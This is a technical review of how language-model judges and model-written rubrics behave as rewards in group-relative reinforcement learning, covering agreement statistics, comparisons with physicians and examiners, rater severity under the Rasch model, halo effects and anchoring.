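When a language model writes the rubric, a second attempt or a different model would produce other criteria. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how much this changes the scores in *RUBAS*, a method for training AI agents to use tools safely. They had three models write rubrics for 200 tasks and compared the resulting scores with those from rubrics that people had revised. On a scale from −1 to 1, the scores differed by an average of 0.115 for GPT-5.1, 0.127 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.136 for Qwen3.5. The comparison favored GPT-5.1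 because the revisers had worked from its rubrics.

GPT-5.1 also wrote five new sets of rubrics for the same tasks, and scores differed by an average of 0.120 between sets. Having the model write new rubrics changed the scores about as much as having people correct its rubrics. Inconsistent grading can't explain this, because programs check nearly all the criteria in RUBAS.

The human-revised rubrics were generally stricter. This would not affect GRPO training if the stricter rubric lowered the score of every response to a prompt by the same amount. Loye and colleagues averaged the scores of eight responses per task before comparing rubrics, so we can't tell from their figures whether two rubrics would rank those eight responses differently.

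In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) suggest that such differences can be expected in software tasks because independently written rubrics may sample different requirements. They therefore treat raw scores as comparable only under the same rubric. GRPO meets this condition when the whole rollout group is graded with one rubric. Within a task, their scores ordered the code changes fairly well, with a change that passed the project's tests outscoring one that failed them about 83% of the time.

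Model-written rubrics do worse when they are compared with rubrics written by people. In *RubricBench* (2026), human evaluators chose the better of two responses with 92.0% accuracy when they followed human-written rubrics, but only 61.0% when they followed model-written ones. Gemini's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People lost as much accuracy as the model did, so a better evaluator would not have solved the problem.

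Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to training in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. They took answers to 105 HealthBench questions and had the model that wrote them, GPT-5.6 Terra, edit each answer to meet every criterion in a model-written rubric. Then they graded the edited answers with the physicians' rubric. Answers edited to meet Qwen3.8-27B's criteria scored no higher than before, and those edited to meet Claude Opus 5's criteria scored slightly higher. Edits that made an answer fail the model-written rubric substantially lowered its score on the physicians' rubric.

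On this evidence, model-written rubrics are better at detecting a decline in quality than at guiding improvement, which is what a training reward has to do. The result may depend on how good the original answers were. If GPT-5.6 Terra's answers already met most of the requirements that both rubrics shared, the edits could only add what the physicians had not asked for, and a weaker policy might have more room to improve.

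## How well do judges agree with experts, and experts with each other?

Even criteria written by physicians are useful as a reward only if the judge applies them as physicians would. Researchers usually check this by having experts and the judge grade the same responses and comparing their verdicts. How much agreement they find depends heavily on which statistic they use.

### Five measures of agreement

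Suppose a doctor and a judge model each give 100 verdicts on the same responses and criteria. The numbers are invented.

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor: met** | 85 | 6 |
| **Doctor: not met** | 6 | 3 |

Percentage agreement is the share of verdicts that match, here (85 + 3) / 100 = 88%. But each grader says "met" 91% of the time, so they would often match even if neither had read the responses.

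Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.88. The expected agreement, pₑ, is how often the graders would agree if each kept the same rate of "met" verdicts but assigned them at random. Here pₑ = 0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.836, so κ = (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.27. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

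Gwet's AC1 has the same formula but a different estimate of chance agreement, pₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the two graders' average share of "met" verdicts. Gwet reasoned that graders guess only on some hard cases, so chance explains little of the agreement when one verdict is very common. Here pₑ = 2 × 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.164, and AC1 = (0.88 − 0.164) / (1 − 0.164) = 0.86.

Macro-F1 averages two scores, one for each verdict, so the rare verdict counts as much as the common one. Each score is twice the number of matches on that verdict, divided by that doubled count plus all the mismatches. The score is 170 / (170 + 12) = 0.93 for "met" and 6 / (6 + 12) = 0.33 for "not met", which average to 0.63.

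The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the reliability ratio estimated from several graders' marks, usually on a scale such as 1 to 5. If "met" is scored as 1 and "not met" as 0, the ICC for the table is about 0.27, the same as kappa. A second version of the ICC measures the reliability of the average of several graders' marks. It is higher, at 0.42 for two graders here.

### Why the measures diverge when most criteria are met

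The next table compares that example with two others. In the middle column, the graders still disagree on 12 verdicts, but "met" and "not met" are equally common. In the last column, the doctor's verdicts are the same as in the original example, and the judge marks everything "met".

| | Most criteria met | Half of criteria met | Judge passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 88% | 88% | 91% |
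| Cohen's kappa | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| ICC (one grader) | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0 |

Kappa drops when most criteria are met because there are few failures to agree on. In the original example, at least one grader said "not met" on 15 verdicts, and both said so on only 3. This effect, known as the prevalence paradox, also appears in *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), an adaptation of HealthBench for Japan. Two physicians reviewed each criterion for faults and gave the same answer 93.7% of the time, nearly always "no issue", yet their kappa was close to zero.

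*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), a test of how well AI agents summarise medical evidence, reports AC1 and macro-F1 beside kappa for this reason. But AC1 can be badly misleading about a judge used for training. The judge that passes everything has the highest AC1 in the table, yet it is useless as a reward because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between responses. Kappa and macro-F1 both reveal this flaw.

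Kappa becomes unstable when failures are rare. If one of the 12 disagreements in the original example became a shared "not met", kappa would rise from 0.27 to 0.36. Publishing the four counts avoids this problem because readers can calculate whatever statistics they need.

Some studies report F1 for the "met" verdict alone, which also depends on how common that verdict is. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had eight judge models check 624 citations in a long report containing deliberate errors. The judges decided whether each source was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim. By the gold labels, 79.3% of the citations passed on relevance and 18.4% on support. One judge, GPT-5-mini, had a much higher F1 on relevance (0.908) than on support (0.710), although its kappa was nearly the same on both (0.636 and 0.649).

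Comparing judges with human experts requires the same statistic for judge-expert agreement and agreement between experts. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between two physicians with AC1 but agreement between the judge and the physicians with macro-F1, so the two figures can't show whether the judge agrees with physicians as well as they agree with each other.

### Medical judges compared with physicians

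The largest check of this kind came with HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in May 2025. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that the data contain 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 cases, where each case pairs one response with one criterion. Nearly every case had verdicts from exactly two physicians. GPT-4.1, the judge, reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that trains open medical models, later ran Gemma-4-31B as the judge on the same cases.

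Two smaller studies, *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) and *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), collected new expert grades. In *PanCanBench*, two oncology fellows and GPT-5 graded answers to real questions from pancreatic cancer patients and their families. *MedHELM* compared clinicians' grades with the average marks of a three-model jury. Hisada and colleagues had two physicians grade each response, then settled the disagreements to produce a gold label for testing nine judge configurations.

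| Study | Material | Measure | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, as described by Borgohain and Mariathas | 29,511 cases | Macro-F1 | 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme | 0.709 |
| *MeditronFO* | The same cases | Macro-F1 | 0.672 | 0.698 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 424 criteria | Kappa | 0.518 | 0.528 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 424 criteria | F1 | 0.855 | 0.838 |
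| Hisada and colleagues | 997 verdicts (911 for the physicians) | Kappa | 0.51 | 0.59 to 0.70 (with the gold label) |
| Bedi and colleagues | 56 responses | ICC of averaged marks | 0.43 | 0.47 |

In every row but one, the judge agrees with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other, or better. The exception is the F1 row for PanCanBench, where GPT-5 scores slightly lower than the fellows, though it scores slightly higher on kappa. With only 424 criteria, chance could explain either difference.

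The MedHELM result is the least certain. The 95% confidence interval for the jury's 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury did better than the clinicians on answers to patients' questions (0.63 against 0.52) but worse on clinical notes (0.31 against 0.46).

The prevalence problem also makes rows hard to compare. HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and 77.0% of their verdicts were "met", which gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. The Japanese physicians disagreed slightly more often, on 24.4% of verdicts, yet their kappa was 0.51, mainly because only about half of the criteria in their sample were met.

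### Is it enough to match human agreement?

Researchers often conclude from such results that a judge is good enough. They argue that experts are the best available standard, so disagreement among experts limits how well any judge can be expected to do. Borgohain and Mariathas, for example, describe physician disagreement as a structural ceiling.

A judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other, so agreement between experts is not a ceiling for the judge. Suppose every verdict has a correct answer, and two doctors are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with each doctor 90% of the time.

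A judge that is right 85% of the time agrees with the gold label 85% of the time. This is higher than the doctors' 82% agreement with each other, even though the judge is less accurate than either doctor. The judge's agreement with one doctor is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 78%. Only this figure is comparable with the 82%, and it correctly places the judge below the doctors.

In JHealthBench-L, all nine judges agreed with the gold label better than the two physicians agreed with each other (macro-F1 0.756). But the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the gold label, while the best judge scored 0.851. This second comparison favors the physicians, because their own verdicts became the gold label wherever they agreed. The judges' true standing relative to the physicians is probably somewhere between the two comparisons.

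*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has a better design. Three senior physicians grade the same responses, and each is scored against a reference built from the other two, while a fourth physician settles any disagreement. The rule for accepting the judge is lenient, though. The judge passes if its macro-F1 is at or above the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. Smaller studies have wider intervals, so the second condition can be easier to meet with less evidence.

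A larger panel of physicians gives a more reliable gold label because one physician's mistake rarely decides the vote. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a jury of ten models checked whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. The jury's kappa with the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician, although the confidence intervals overlap.

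Even a fair comparison is easy to pass when experts agree poorly with each other. Bedi and colleagues also tested BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar a response's wording is to a reference text. Its ICC with the clinicians was 0.44, slightly above the clinicians' 0.43 with each other. By the usual argument, BERTScore would be good enough to replace a clinician, even though it doesn't check any criterion.

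The essay-scoring limits avoid this problem because they include an absolute minimum, a weighted kappa of 0.70. Weighted and ordinary kappa are the same for yes-or-no verdicts, so GPT-5's kappa of 0.53 in PanCanBench is far below that minimum, even with some allowance for a two-level scale. The fellows' own kappa of 0.52 suggests that their verdicts are a weak standard.

Two judges can agree with experts about equally well and still make different errors. In the citation benchmark, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had similar F1 scores on factual support (0.671 and 0.649), but GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the citations that supported their claims, while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. Their F1 scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 14% of the unsupported citations and GPT-OSS-120B about 2%. A policy trained with GPT-5.4-mini would more often be rewarded for bad citations, while one trained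 with GPT-OSS-120B would often get no reward for good ones.

### Why experts disagree

The remedy for low human agreement depends on its cause. If two doctors disagree about whether a reply lists the warning signs of a serious fever, one of them may have missed a sentence. Better training, a second look or more raters would help with that. If the criterion is vague, it needs to be rewritten. The doctors may also disagree about medicine, such as how old a feverish baby must be before a parent can safely wait. More raters would then measure the split more precisely but wouldn't resolve it.

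In HealthBench, unusual raters account for very little of the disagreement among physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians with outlying grading patterns, and removing their verdicts lowered the rate of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points. Ordinary carelessness is harder to rule out, because no physician graded the same case twice.

Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians had earlier labelled some of the prompts by whether they involved uncertainty and why. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the only uncertainty was an open medical question. Doctors can agree on whether a response meets a criterion such as admitting that the evidence is mixed, even if they disagree about the evidence itself.

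This weakly supports fixing prompts and criteria before attributing disagreement to the medicine itself, since these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The wording of the criteria explains even less. Evaluative criteria produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones, but 34 different criteria are too few to determine how much vague wording matters.

The citation benchmark has a clearer example of a faulty criterion. Its instructions for judging relevance included checking whether the source supported the claim, which was supposed to be a separate criterion. The models that helped label the data often disagreed about sources that were on topic but contradicted the claim. Separating the two criteria might fix this problem, which more careful grading would not do.

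Bar examiners agreed with each other less than leading language models did in a Thai study where the grading rules left a point open. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three trained bar examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 exam answers, using the official grading rules and a model answer. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but also works for several graders and for marks on a scale. Alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for a panel of three leading models.

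The examiners' alpha was much lower than the models' almost entirely because of three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the section of law that decides the case. The grading rules give a correct conclusion 0 or 1 point out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good, but don't cover a missing citation. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Without the three answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models.

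Of the 26 models, 22 graded the disputed answers in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the strict examiner's reading. The sample is tiny, but it shows how a reward could settle a dispute without anybody deciding it. A developer who picks the judge that agrees best with the examiners will get the majority's reading, and the judge's consistency will hide that there was a choice. The people responsible for the exam should decide how much to deduct for a missing citation and write that into the rules. Until they do, a developer could leave missing citations out of the reward.

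### What pooled agreement hides

All the figures in the table of medical studies combine verdicts on many criteria, so a high average can hide a criterion that the judge grades badly. Suppose the judge grades 100 replies about the feverish baby. It agrees with doctors on 97% of verdicts for three of the criteria but on only 60% for the fourth, telling the parent of a very young baby to see a doctor. Pooled agreement is still 88%, although the judge is unreliable on the criterion worth 4 of the 10 points.

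Gumus found a similar pattern when two judge models graded the same answers. The judges agreed on 94% of decisions, but most of their disagreement was about the penalty for citing an irrelevant source. It subtracts 4 points, more than any positive criterion in the rubric adds. The agents' ranking also changed depending on which judge graded them.

Pooled kappa can be high even when kappa is zero on every criterion, so correcting for chance does not solve the problem. Suppose doctors find that 95 of 100 replies recommend fluids and 5 ask how old the baby is. A judge that never reads the replies could pass all of them on fluids and fail all of them on age. It would match the doctors on 95% of the 200 verdicts, with a pooled kappa of 0.90, while giving every reply the same score.

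Calculating agreement separately for each criterion reveals where a judge fails. In the citation benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a kappa of 0.675 on factual support, one of the best results, but only 0.322 on relevance, the worst of the eight judges. Leung and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a judge for each criterion instead of one for the whole rubric.

A judge that does well on one kind of criterion may not do well on another. The physicians' verdicts in HealthBench cover only 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, while the full benchmark has 48,562, most of them written for a single conversation. Gemma-4-31B did slightly better than the physicians on the recurring criteria. But when *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade another model's answers on the full benchmark, the score was 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published score, which used GPT-4.1 as the judge.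 On the recurring criteria alone, the score was 6.4 points lower. The two judges therefore differ in opposite directions on the two kinds of criteria, and without physicians' verdicts on the conversation-specific ones, we can't tell which judge is right about them.

When rubrics are written for a single prompt, it is difficult to check each criterion separately, because each applies to only a few responses. A developer could group similar criteria, such as all those about urgent care. A more direct test for GRPO would use pairs of responses to the same prompt that received different expert verdicts on a criterion, and count how often the judge gives the better verdict to the response the experts rated higher. The judge that never reads the replies would score zero, because it gives both responses the same verdict. This test requires experts to grade several responses to each prompt, but the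 physicians in JHealthBench-L graded only one per conversation.

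## Are some judges harsher than others, and does training notice?

A judge's disagreements with experts may mostly run in one direction. Two judges can rank the same responses identically even though one gives far lower marks. Specialists in educational measurement call a systematic tendency to score low "severity" and a systematic tendency to score high "leniency". Correlation with expert marks can't reveal either, because it ignores the overall level of the scores.

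### The many-facet Rasch model

The usual tool for measuring severity is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula in compact form, and Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain its terms. In slightly simplified notation:

log( P(c) / P(c − 1) ) = θ − δ − α − τ

P(c) is the probability that the judge gives mark c, and P(c − 1) is the probability of the next lower mark. The terms on the right are:

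- θ, the quality of the response
- δ, the difficulty of the criterion
- α, the severity of the judge
- τ, the threshold for mark c, which allows the step from 4 to 5 to be harder than the step from 2 to 3

All four are measured on the same scale, in logits. A yes-or-no criterion has only one threshold, which we can set to zero because the criterion's difficulty already accounts for it.

Suppose a reply about the feverish baby has a quality of 1, and the criterion "asks how old the baby is" has a difficulty of 0.5. For a lenient judge with a severity of −1, the right side is 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the reply passes with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) = 0.82. For a severe judge with a severity of +1, the right side is 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the probability is 0.38, so the same reply usually fails.

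The model is most useful when raters grade different work. A teacher whose average mark is low may be strict or may have received weak essays, and the model separates these explanations by linking teachers through the essays they share. Language models can all grade every response, so comparing their plain averages often gives the same answer.

The basic model gives each judge one severity that applies to every response and criterion. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) lets a human rater's severity vary with the item and the person graded, and a score can also depend on whom the rater graded just before. Whether severity matters in training depends largely on exceptions to the basic model like these.

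### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli chose the hypotheses and analyses for the August 2026 audit before collecting the data. Twelve models from four providers graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam. Eleven of them also graded 1,400 English essays from a public collection called ASAP. Each model graded every essay three times, and the study cost about $460.

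The ENEM scale runs from 0 to 1,000 and adds up five competencies worth 200 points each. Llama 3.3 70B's marks averaged 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below them, a difference of 219 points. Yet all 12 judges' marks correlated with the human marks at between .47 and .56, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation would have seen little difference between the most lenient and the most severe.

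The human ENEM marks came from essay-correction websites that don't document their raters, so they are a weak basis for calling a judge too harsh, though the spread between judges doesn't depend on them. The English essays have a better human comparison because two trained raters marked each one. Those raters' averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. A range across eleven judges is naturally wider than one across two people, but the standard deviation of severity, which allows for this, was still 8 to 15 times larger among the judges.

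Sunkavalli also broke down the variance of the ENEM scores by source. The last column of this table applies the result to a rollout group in which one judge grades every response.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | Effect within a rollout group |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 3.5% | Cancels, because all responses answer one prompt |
| Differences between essays on a topic | 56.7% | Remains, and is what the reward should measure |
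| Judge severity | 16.7% | Cancels |
| Judge's severity on a particular topic | 1.0% | Cancels |
| Judge's severity on a particular essay | 14.3% | Remains |
| Repeated grading by the same judge | 7.8% | Remains |

Judge severity is the largest source of error in the table, and GRPO removes it. But judges' reactions to individual essays account for nearly as much error, and GRPO doesn't remove that. These reactions would probably account for a larger share in training, because one policy's attempts differ less from each other than different students' essays do.

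The judges' severity also depended on how good the essay was. On ENEM, they averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below for the strongest fifth. Some of this pattern is an artefact, because essays with very high human marks include some that a rater overmarked. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one rater's marks and compared the judges with the other rater. On two of the four essay sets, all 11 judges were still more lenient with weak essays than with strong ones. The third set showed no such effect, and the fourth showed the reverse.

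Rewording the instructions changed the judges' severity ranking only slightly in Portuguese (a rank correlation of .89) but much more in English (.56). A developer who measures severity with one prompt therefore can't assume the result holds for another.

### Newer versions of the same judge

Providers' updates changed severity in all five comparisons by more than chance would explain.

| Older and newer judge | Change in average ENEM mark |
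|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The direction of the shifts wasn't predictable, even within one model family. All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so changes in how it served the models may explain some of the shifts.

Agreement with human marks changed in four of the five comparisons, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that such drift would change severity but leave agreement the same. An agreement check can therefore also detect an update, though it doesn't show how far the marks moved or in which direction.

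Sunkavalli's second prediction, that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with humans, also failed. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap involved a difference of .029 in weighted kappa, and chance alone could produce differences of up to .107. The test could have missed smaller effects. Severity greatly affects the marks themselves, but the test gives no reason to think it misleads developers who rank judges by agreement.

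### Halo, and a result that reversed

Halo is the effect of a judge's general impression of a response on its scores for separate criteria. A calm, well-organised reply about the baby might get credit for warning signs that it never lists. Halo doesn't cancel in GRPO, because it differs from one response to the next.

To measure halo, Sunkavalli used the Rasch model to predict each competency score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. If a judge graded the competencies separately, the remaining errors should be uncorrelated. Across the 12 judges, the errors had an average correlation of .26. The planned comparison was with a correlation of .15 for trained human raters, and the difference narrowly met the criterion for saying that judges show more halo than people.

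But the human figure came from different essays, written in another language and graded with another rubric. When Sunkavalli had the judges grade the same English essays as the human raters, on the same traits, the result reversed. The median judge's halo score was .19 on one essay set and .37 on the other, while the human raters scored .36 and .47 on the first and .53 and .59 on the second. The same human raters had scored between .00 and .26 in the earlier analysis, which used a different calibration. Because the measure is so sensitive to the method, it is still unclear whether judges show more halo than people.

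Halo was lower when judges graded each competency in a separate call. Six of the cheaper judges regraded 125 essays this way, and the median correlation fell from .31 to .16, with five of the six improving. For a rubric reward, this supports asking for one verdict at a time, although that costs more than asking for all of them at once. It also weighs against implicit aggregation, which produces only a single mark, so any halo can't be seen.

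### What anchor essays correct

Developers can use anchor essays, which have trusted human marks, to estimate how harsh a judge is and adjust its scores. Without adjustment, the judges' typical error on ENEM was 191 points. Subtracting the average offset reduced it to 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Linear equating, which also corrects for a stretched or compressed scale, reduced it to 154. A more flexible method reduced it only to 178 because it overfitted the anchors.

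The gain was much larger for pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. These figures treat the human marks as correct.

In GRPO, anchoring mostly corrects what subtracting the group mean already corrects. The 154 to 160 points that remain come partly from noise in the human marks. The rest comes from the judge scoring particular essays too harshly or too leniently, which applying the same adjustment to every score can't remove. Anchors are more useful to developers whose reward includes a pass mark or who compare scores from different judges.

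### Severity in other tasks

Sachdeva and Boudol fitted Rasch models to nine language models that rated social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness, from general sentiment to calls for genocide. All nine were more lenient than the median human, meaning that they found comments hateful more readily, whereas 11 of Sunkavalli's 12 essay judges were more severe than the human marks. Severity therefore seems to depend on both the judge and the task, so a judge's severity on essays is a poor guide to its severity on medical replies.

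Severity also varied within the task. Of the 90 combinations of question and model, 30 departed significantly from the model's general severity. The language models were more lenient than expected on the overall hate speech question and mostly more severe on violence and genocide. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly more severe, and these were the four that scored lowest on a general index of capability. All nine were more likely to judge comments about Muslims hateful than the Rasch model predicted, and mostly less likely to judge comments about gay people hateful.

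Their analysis also found that the thresholds between marks were out of order on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, so a higher mark didn't reliably correspond to a more hateful comment. The models still agreed closely on the violence question, with an alpha of 0.758. A developer who asks a judge for marks from 1 to 10 can check for this problem and merge levels that don't work.

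Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared 17 open-weight judges with human raters on 1,600 news summaries in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. They used a Rasch model to account for severity, then measured how hard each summary was to rate by how far its ratings strayed from the model's predictions. Humans and judges found different summaries hard to rate. Even with the larger judges and only expert raters, the correlation between human and judge results was .69 for summary quality but .09 for difficulty. Judges had the most trouble rating consistency (whether a summary is faithful to its source), while humans had more trouble with coherence.

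Jiao, Song and Lee compared ten older models with human raters in *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026). They warn that their sample is too small to rank the models. It consisted of 120 texts by 30 students of Chinese, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2025). One model's weighted kappa with the first human rater was 0.20 on a storytelling task and 0.72 on an email task, so a developer who tested only one task would have judged the model very differently depending on which one they chose.

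### What cancels in group-relative training

Suppose a judge's severity turns every reward R in a group into a + bR, where a is an offset and b is a positive scale factor. The group's mean becomes a + b × mean, and its standard deviation becomes b × SD. The advantage is then

A′ = (a + bR − a − b × mean) / (b × SD) = (R − mean) / SD = A

The offset cancels, as in the earlier examples, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale factor b too, so a judge that compresses the scale evenly does no harm in ordinary GRPO. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so b stays in the advantage, and prompts on which the judge uses a narrow range of scores have less influence on the policy.

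The spacing of rewards within a group matters as well as their order, so *RecurSE* (2026), a method that trains judges with group-relative rewards, goes slightly too far in concluding that only the relative ranking within the group matters. Rewards of 0, 1 and 4 have the same order as 0, 3 and 4, but the middle response has an advantage of −0.39 in the first group and +0.39 in the second.

The next table applies several kinds of severity to the four rewards from the feverish-baby example.

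| What happens to the rewards | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| The judge takes off 0.15 | 0.65, 0.45, 0.25, 0.05 | The same |
| The judge halves every reward | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | The same |
| The judge takes off 0.4, and the formula raises negative rewards to 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 | +1.51, +0.30, −0.90, −0.90 |
| The judge takes off 0.4, and the pass mark is 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
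| A second judge, more lenient by 0.3, grades responses 3 and 4 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 | +1.34, −0.45, +0.45, −1.34 |

Severity in the Rasch sense doesn't cancel exactly either. It is constant in logits, but the reward depends on probabilities, which can't go below 0 or above 1. Take the two judges from the worked example, and two replies with qualities of 1 and 3. The lenient judge passes them with probabilities of 0.82 and 0.97, a difference of 0.15. The severe judge passes them with probabilities of 0.38 and 0.82, a difference of 0.44, which is nearly three times as large. For weaker replies, with qualities of −1 and 1, the lenient judge's difference is larger (0.44 against 0.30). A judge that separates replies well at the start of a run may therefore be too lenient by the end, when most replies pass most criteria.

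### Clipping and pass marks

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* clips its rewards, which means it limits them to a fixed range. So does the baseline rubric reward that Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) used to train an image model in *When Rubrics Fail*. If a severe judge applies enough penalties, several responses end up at zero and the policy can't learn which of them was better. This effect follows from the arithmetic, but neither study isolated it in training.

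*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) has a related rule that gives a response zero reward when the program can't read the judge's output. A formatting mistake by the judge therefore has the same effect as extreme harshness, but only on that response.

A pass mark has a stronger effect. If every response in a group passes, or every one fails, the policy learns nothing from that group, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) also points out. Gates work similarly. How often a whole group passes or fails depends on the judge. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained policies on the same prompts and rubrics with three different judges and reports slightly fewer such groups with Qwen3-235B, which is some evidence of this failure in real training. Outside training, Gumus cites a benchmark of adolescent health conversations in which changing the judge moved the pass rates of three out of four models by 9 to 22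 percentage points.

### Leniency toward some responses

Training runs provide more evidence about judges that are more lenient with one kind of response than about any other way cancellation can fail. Suppose four replies all deserve 0.6, but the judge adds 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 to their scores, from shortest to longest. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. These are as large as those in the table above, although they result only from the judge's leniency toward longer replies.

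*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) makes the same point about a reward from a neural network instead of a rubric. That reward includes a correction that depends on response length, so subtracting the group's mean doesn't remove it, and the division enlarges its share of the advantage. In the group-relative version of the experiment, responses grew by a third, and 97% of them hit the length limit by the end.

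In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with five different judges on the prompts and rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer one mark. After training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% of the model's medical answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with 16% after training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 4% before training. Much of the extra length was probably unnecessary, because when the researchers added a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini, the average answer shrank by half and its score didn't fall.

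The trained models also differed in quality. Their HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge scored highest, but GPT-4o-mini also graded this evaluation. When another judge regraded the answers, the model trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.332 and the one trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 0.308. On science questions, which need no judge, accuracy ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%, but the range narrowed to between 36.1% and 38.4% when the researchers varied the order of the answer choices.

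The choice of judge therefore does affect training, though these experiments can't show how much of the effect is due to severity, since the judges also differ in accuracy. The effect isn't always large. The three judges in *QUBRIC* produced policies of comparable quality, although responses hit the length limit more often with Claude Sonnet, which rewarded longer ones. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of caregiver agents, the training judge and a judge from another family ranked 2,000 conversations with a correlation of 0.91. However, those conversations came from 200 scenarios, and differences between scenarios raise the correlation without helping GRPO.

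Severity can also vary by criterion. Gumus's two judges, for example, disagreed on the penalty for irrelevant sources. Fan and colleagues showed that a constant difference on one criterion cancels out. But a judge that fails to credit some of the responses that meet a criterion also changes how much that criterion counts.

### Two judges in one group

When different judges grade responses in the same group, even a constant difference in harshness between the judges still affects the responses' relative scores. In the last row of the table above, responses 2 and 3 swap ranks only because a more lenient judge graded response 3.

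Developers trying to improve the reward can end up using different judges for responses in the same group. In one training condition in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of safety judges, a second judge scores any response the first is uncertain about. Some responses in a group may then get the first judge's probability as their reward, while others get a 0 or 1 from the second. This design has been used in real training, but the harm from one judge being harsher than the other has so far only been derived in theory.

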